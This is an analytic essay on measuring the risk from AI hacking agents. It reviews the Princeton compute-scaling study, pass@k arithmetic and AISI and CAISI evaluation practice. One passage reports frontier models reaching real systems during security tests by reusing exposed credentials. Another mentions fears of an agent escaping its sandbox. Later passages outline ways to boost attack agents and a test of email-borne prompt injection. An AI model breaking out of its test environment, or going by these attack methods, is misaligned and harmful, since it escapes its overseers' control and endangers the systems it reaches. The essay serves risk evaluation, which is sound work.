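The events of autumn 2026 show the risk of publishing attack systems to help defenders, as Xu and colleagues did. The NCSC described the attackers' programs as software "originally designed for red teaming", the same purpose that Xu's team and Singer's team gave for theirs. A defensive purpose does little to stop criminals from using a tool, but defenders use these tools too, so the events don't prove that publishing them does more harm than good.

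The paper also suggests that developers could defend against such attacks by checking their models' answers more strictly or trying to make the models unlearn attack techniques. Xu and colleagues doubted that either would be reliable, and the spread of open models has made both less useful. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the recent attacks partly to "cheap, capable open models" and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

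Their other proposals involve monitoring the victim's network. An attacker will probably keep the LLM on an outside machine, so defenders can look for instructions coming in and results going out. Defenders can also watch for the odd commands an LLM produces when it makes things up, though this should become harder as models make fewer mistakes.

Detection looks like the more promising approach for now. Martin reports that the NCSC found the new attack programs noisy and easy to spot, while warning that future ones might be stealthier. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 52% on evading detection, barely above the older model's 51%.

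Xu and colleagues end their discussion with a remark on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI agents that approach or surpass human intelligence and might try to harm people. They had considered the danger of such an agent "escaping from the box" when they isolated their test network, and they proposed AutoAttacker as a benchmark for research on defences. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did reach real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

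## What did the Princeton collaboration add about measuring risk?

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, published in May 2025, Wei and colleagues argued that most safety tests understate the risk from hacking agents because an attacker can use computing power to improve an agent. In the main experiment, less than $36 of computing raised an open model's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%. Nearly all of that gain came from letting the agent retry each exercise, which helps an attacker only where a failed attempt has few consequences.

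Boyi Wei and Benedikt Stroebl are joint first authors, and Zhou Li is also an author. No statement of who did what has been found, so Xu's contribution is unknown. Wei and colleagues presented the work at workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML before NeurIPS published it in its datasets and benchmarks track in 2025. Two OpenAI grants paid for part of the work.

### Why a fixed test can mislead

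An evaluator normally picks one agent, one set of instructions and a limit on how long the agent may run, then reports a score. An attacker can change any of these. Wei and colleagues imagine an attacker dividing a fixed computing budget between preparing the agent beforehand and running it against the target. They want evaluators to report how much the attacker's success rises with that budget. In *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a summary for a Princeton policy blog, Wei describes the result as a bubble around the model that grows with the attacker's freedom to change things.

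Hacking suits this kind of improvement because success is easy to check, so an attacker's program can build on the attempts that worked without an expert's help. Hacking also brings in money that could pay for a great deal of computing. Wei puts the yearly takings from ransomware at over $1 billion.

The risk depends heavily on whether the attacker can reset the target. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can install a private copy and attack it a hundred times, but an intruder in a company's live network may lock an account or set off an alarm with the first mistake. Wei and colleagues call the first kind of target non-stateful and the second stateful, and they assume that a stateful target allows only one attempt. This is a simplification, because a criminal who doesn't mind which company pays can move on to another after a failure, which is much like retrying.

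### Five ways to improve an agent

The two simplest changes an attacker can make are to run the agent more times on the same task and to let each attempt run longer. The attacker can also revise the instructions by having the model read the record of a failed attempt and write advice for the next one. In self-training, the attacker collects the agent's successful attempts at practice tasks and trains the model on them. The attacker can also have the model redesign the agent's workflow, the program that governs how it plans and uses its tools, and keep the version that does best on practice tasks.

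None of these methods needs a human expert or a stronger model. Repeated attempts and revised instructions need a target the attacker can reset. Longer attempts, self-training and a new workflow could all help against a target that allows only one try, as long as the attacker does any practising elsewhere.

### Scoring repeated attempts

The study scores repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an agent has made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

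pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. Its pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25. There are 792 ways to choose five of the runs, and 126 of them contain only failures, so its pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84.

A benchmark score averages this figure over all the tasks, and the average usually rises more slowly than the example suggests. An agent with a 58% chance on every task would solve practically all of them within ten attempts. The agent in the Princeton study averaged 58% on its first attempt but reached only about 81% after ten, because it almost never solved some of the tasks.

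The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they aren't when each one draws on advice from the last. For revised instructions, Wei and colleagues instead counted the share of tasks solved by the k-th attempt.

### What the experiment found

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wei and colleagues tested it on three CTF benchmarks, but the 40% figure is from just one, InterCode CTF, which takes its tasks from a competition for high-school students. After removing 10 broken tasks, they set some aside for practice and kept 36 for the test.

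In the baseline, the agent had one attempt of up to 20 rounds at each test task and solved 58% of them, or about 21. The budget was 8 hours on an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, which costs under $36, or about a dollar per task. That is enough for up to 33 attempts at each task, or up to 15 if the model revises its instructions after each failure.

Revised instructions did best, raising the number of solved tasks by more than 40%, from a baseline of about 21 to more than 29. But a table in the paper's appendix, which gives the average number of the 36 tasks still unsolved, suggests that the revised instructions themselves contributed little.

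| Attempts | Plain retries | Revised instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 10.1 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Ten plain attempts improve on the 58% baseline by about 39%, and ten attempts with revised instructions by about 40%. The largest gap between the two methods, at the fifth attempt, is less than one task. The first row compares the unmodified agent with itself, and that gap is more than one task, so chance could explain the whole difference between the methods.

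The 40% therefore mostly reflects the difference between one attempt and many. Wei and colleagues could fairly answer that attackers do retry, so a single-attempt score is the wrong measure for any target that can be reset. Still, they describe the result as an improvement in the agent's capability, which is generous when the agent hardly changed.

Gains were much smaller for a single attempt, which is what matters when a target cannot be reset. Raising the limit from 20 rounds to 30 cut the average number of failures from 16.2 to 15.1, but raising it beyond 40 brought no further gain. In one run with a limit of 60, the agent gave the same answer from the fifth round to the last. Two rounds of workflow revision cut failures to 13.2, which means three more tasks solved, a gain of about 15%, and nine rounds of revision did no better.

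Wei and colleagues tested self-training, in which a model learns from its own successful runs. They report that five passes through just 33 such runs from the practice tasks improved the model's scores on test tasks it had not seen in training. Ten passes raised its single-attempt score on the practice tasks but made its attempts more alike, so it did worse when given many tries. It also got stuck repeating itself twice as often.

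However, the benefit of self-training is doubtful. The appendix lists an average of 16.8 failures per run after five passes, slightly more than the 16.2 without training. The two results may come from different sets of runs, but a large effect should appear in both. Self-training also used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours, leaving little for extra attempts.

The other two benchmarks were much too hard for this model. With 20 rounds it solved an average of 2.6 of the 40 tasks in Cybench, which come from four hacking competitions, and 6.5 of the 200 in NYU CTF. Raising the limit from 10 rounds to 30 increased the average number of tasks solved by less than two on either benchmark.

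Wei and colleagues say their methods are simple and "only scratch the surface" of what an attacker could do. A real attacker could give the agent a web browser, have a person study its failures, or use more advanced training. The results are therefore a reasonable lower bound on the scores an attacker could reach on these exercises, but not on harm, because nobody knows how much damage solving a few more school puzzles would lead to. The $36 also excludes the cost of the trial and error that, by the researchers' own account, self-training and workflow revision typically require.

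### Advice for evaluators and lawmakers

At a minimum, Wei and colleagues ask evaluators to raise the number of attempts and rounds until scores level off, and to show that the scores have done so. They also want targets that can be reset to be assessed separately from those that cannot. Both recommendations hold despite the weaknesses of the 40% figure, because they follow from the fact that a score depends on the limits the evaluator sets.

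The legal argument is more speculative. In American negligence law, it matters whether a risk was foreseeable, and Wei suggests that the bubble is a better guide to foreseeability than a single score because it shows how easily someone could make a harmful change. A developer could hardly call a $36 modification unforeseeable. But a court would presumably also ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and scores on CTF exercises are weak evidence of that.

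Wei also points to SB-1047, the vetoed California bill that would have placed some fine-tuned versions of a model (versions with further training) under the same oversight as the original. But a rule limited to fine-tuning would miss most of what the Princeton team tested, because self-training is the only one of the five changes that alters the model. Self-training also has the weakest evidence of the five.

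### How evaluators treat budgets in 2026

Government evaluators have since moved toward what Wei and colleagues recommended, at least on budgets. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. The newest models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

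There is little sign that the Princeton paper prompted this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI researchers, does not cite it in its main text. Two other papers from 2026, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, cite it.

The newer results also make it hard to follow the advice to test until scores level off. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, so there was no obvious place to stop. McFadyen and colleagues consider a score level once it grows by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in the budget. By that standard, none of the ten models they examined on AISI's 71 CTF tasks had levelled off at 50 million tokens.

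As an alternative, Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is closer to what a criminal would want to know. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the agent to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with an 80% success rate, the leading models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. The institute now tests models at several token budgets and is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing still lets models complete harder tasks. It has kept fixed limits for some comparisons, such as a test of open models against closed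 ones in which each model got five attempts per task at 2.5 million tokens each.

Longer attempts may now matter more than extra ones. The Princeton agent stopped benefiting from more rounds at 40, whereas newer models can stay on task through a long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones at the same total cost. On a benchmark of general command-line tasks, splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the average success rate from 66% to 72%, but newer models gained less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with the split. They did not repeat this comparison on hacking tasks.

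The pattern is less clear on Cybench. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models levelled off within about 50 tool calls, although DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800. The early plateau may only mean that Cybench has become easy. *Section 3*, an unofficial web version of part of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, lists a pass@1 of 100% for the model on the 35 Cybench tasks tested. *Beyond Success Rate* also covers a defensive benchmark, on which higher spending did not reliably improve results. If that holds more widely, attackers gain more from a larger budget than defenders do.

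The number of attempts allowed still affects how a result looks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on AISI's simulated company network The Last Ones. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. By the formula above, its pass@1 is 0.1 and its pass@5 is 0.5. Pass@1 is the better guide to an attack on one particular company, but even it may be too high, because the test network had no active defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty.

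Evaluators have done less to account for attackers who change the agent itself. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffolding throughout and, like the Princeton team, present their results as a lower bound. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 does not mention testing a retrained version, although Moonshot AI, the model's developer, planned to release its weights, which would let anyone retrain it.

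CAISI came closer to the Princeton approach when it tested a different danger, hidden instructions in an email or document that hijack someone else's agent. It started with 31 known attacks, used practice tasks to find the one that worked best in each situation, and then measured that attack on new tasks. It did this "to simulate real attacker threat models".
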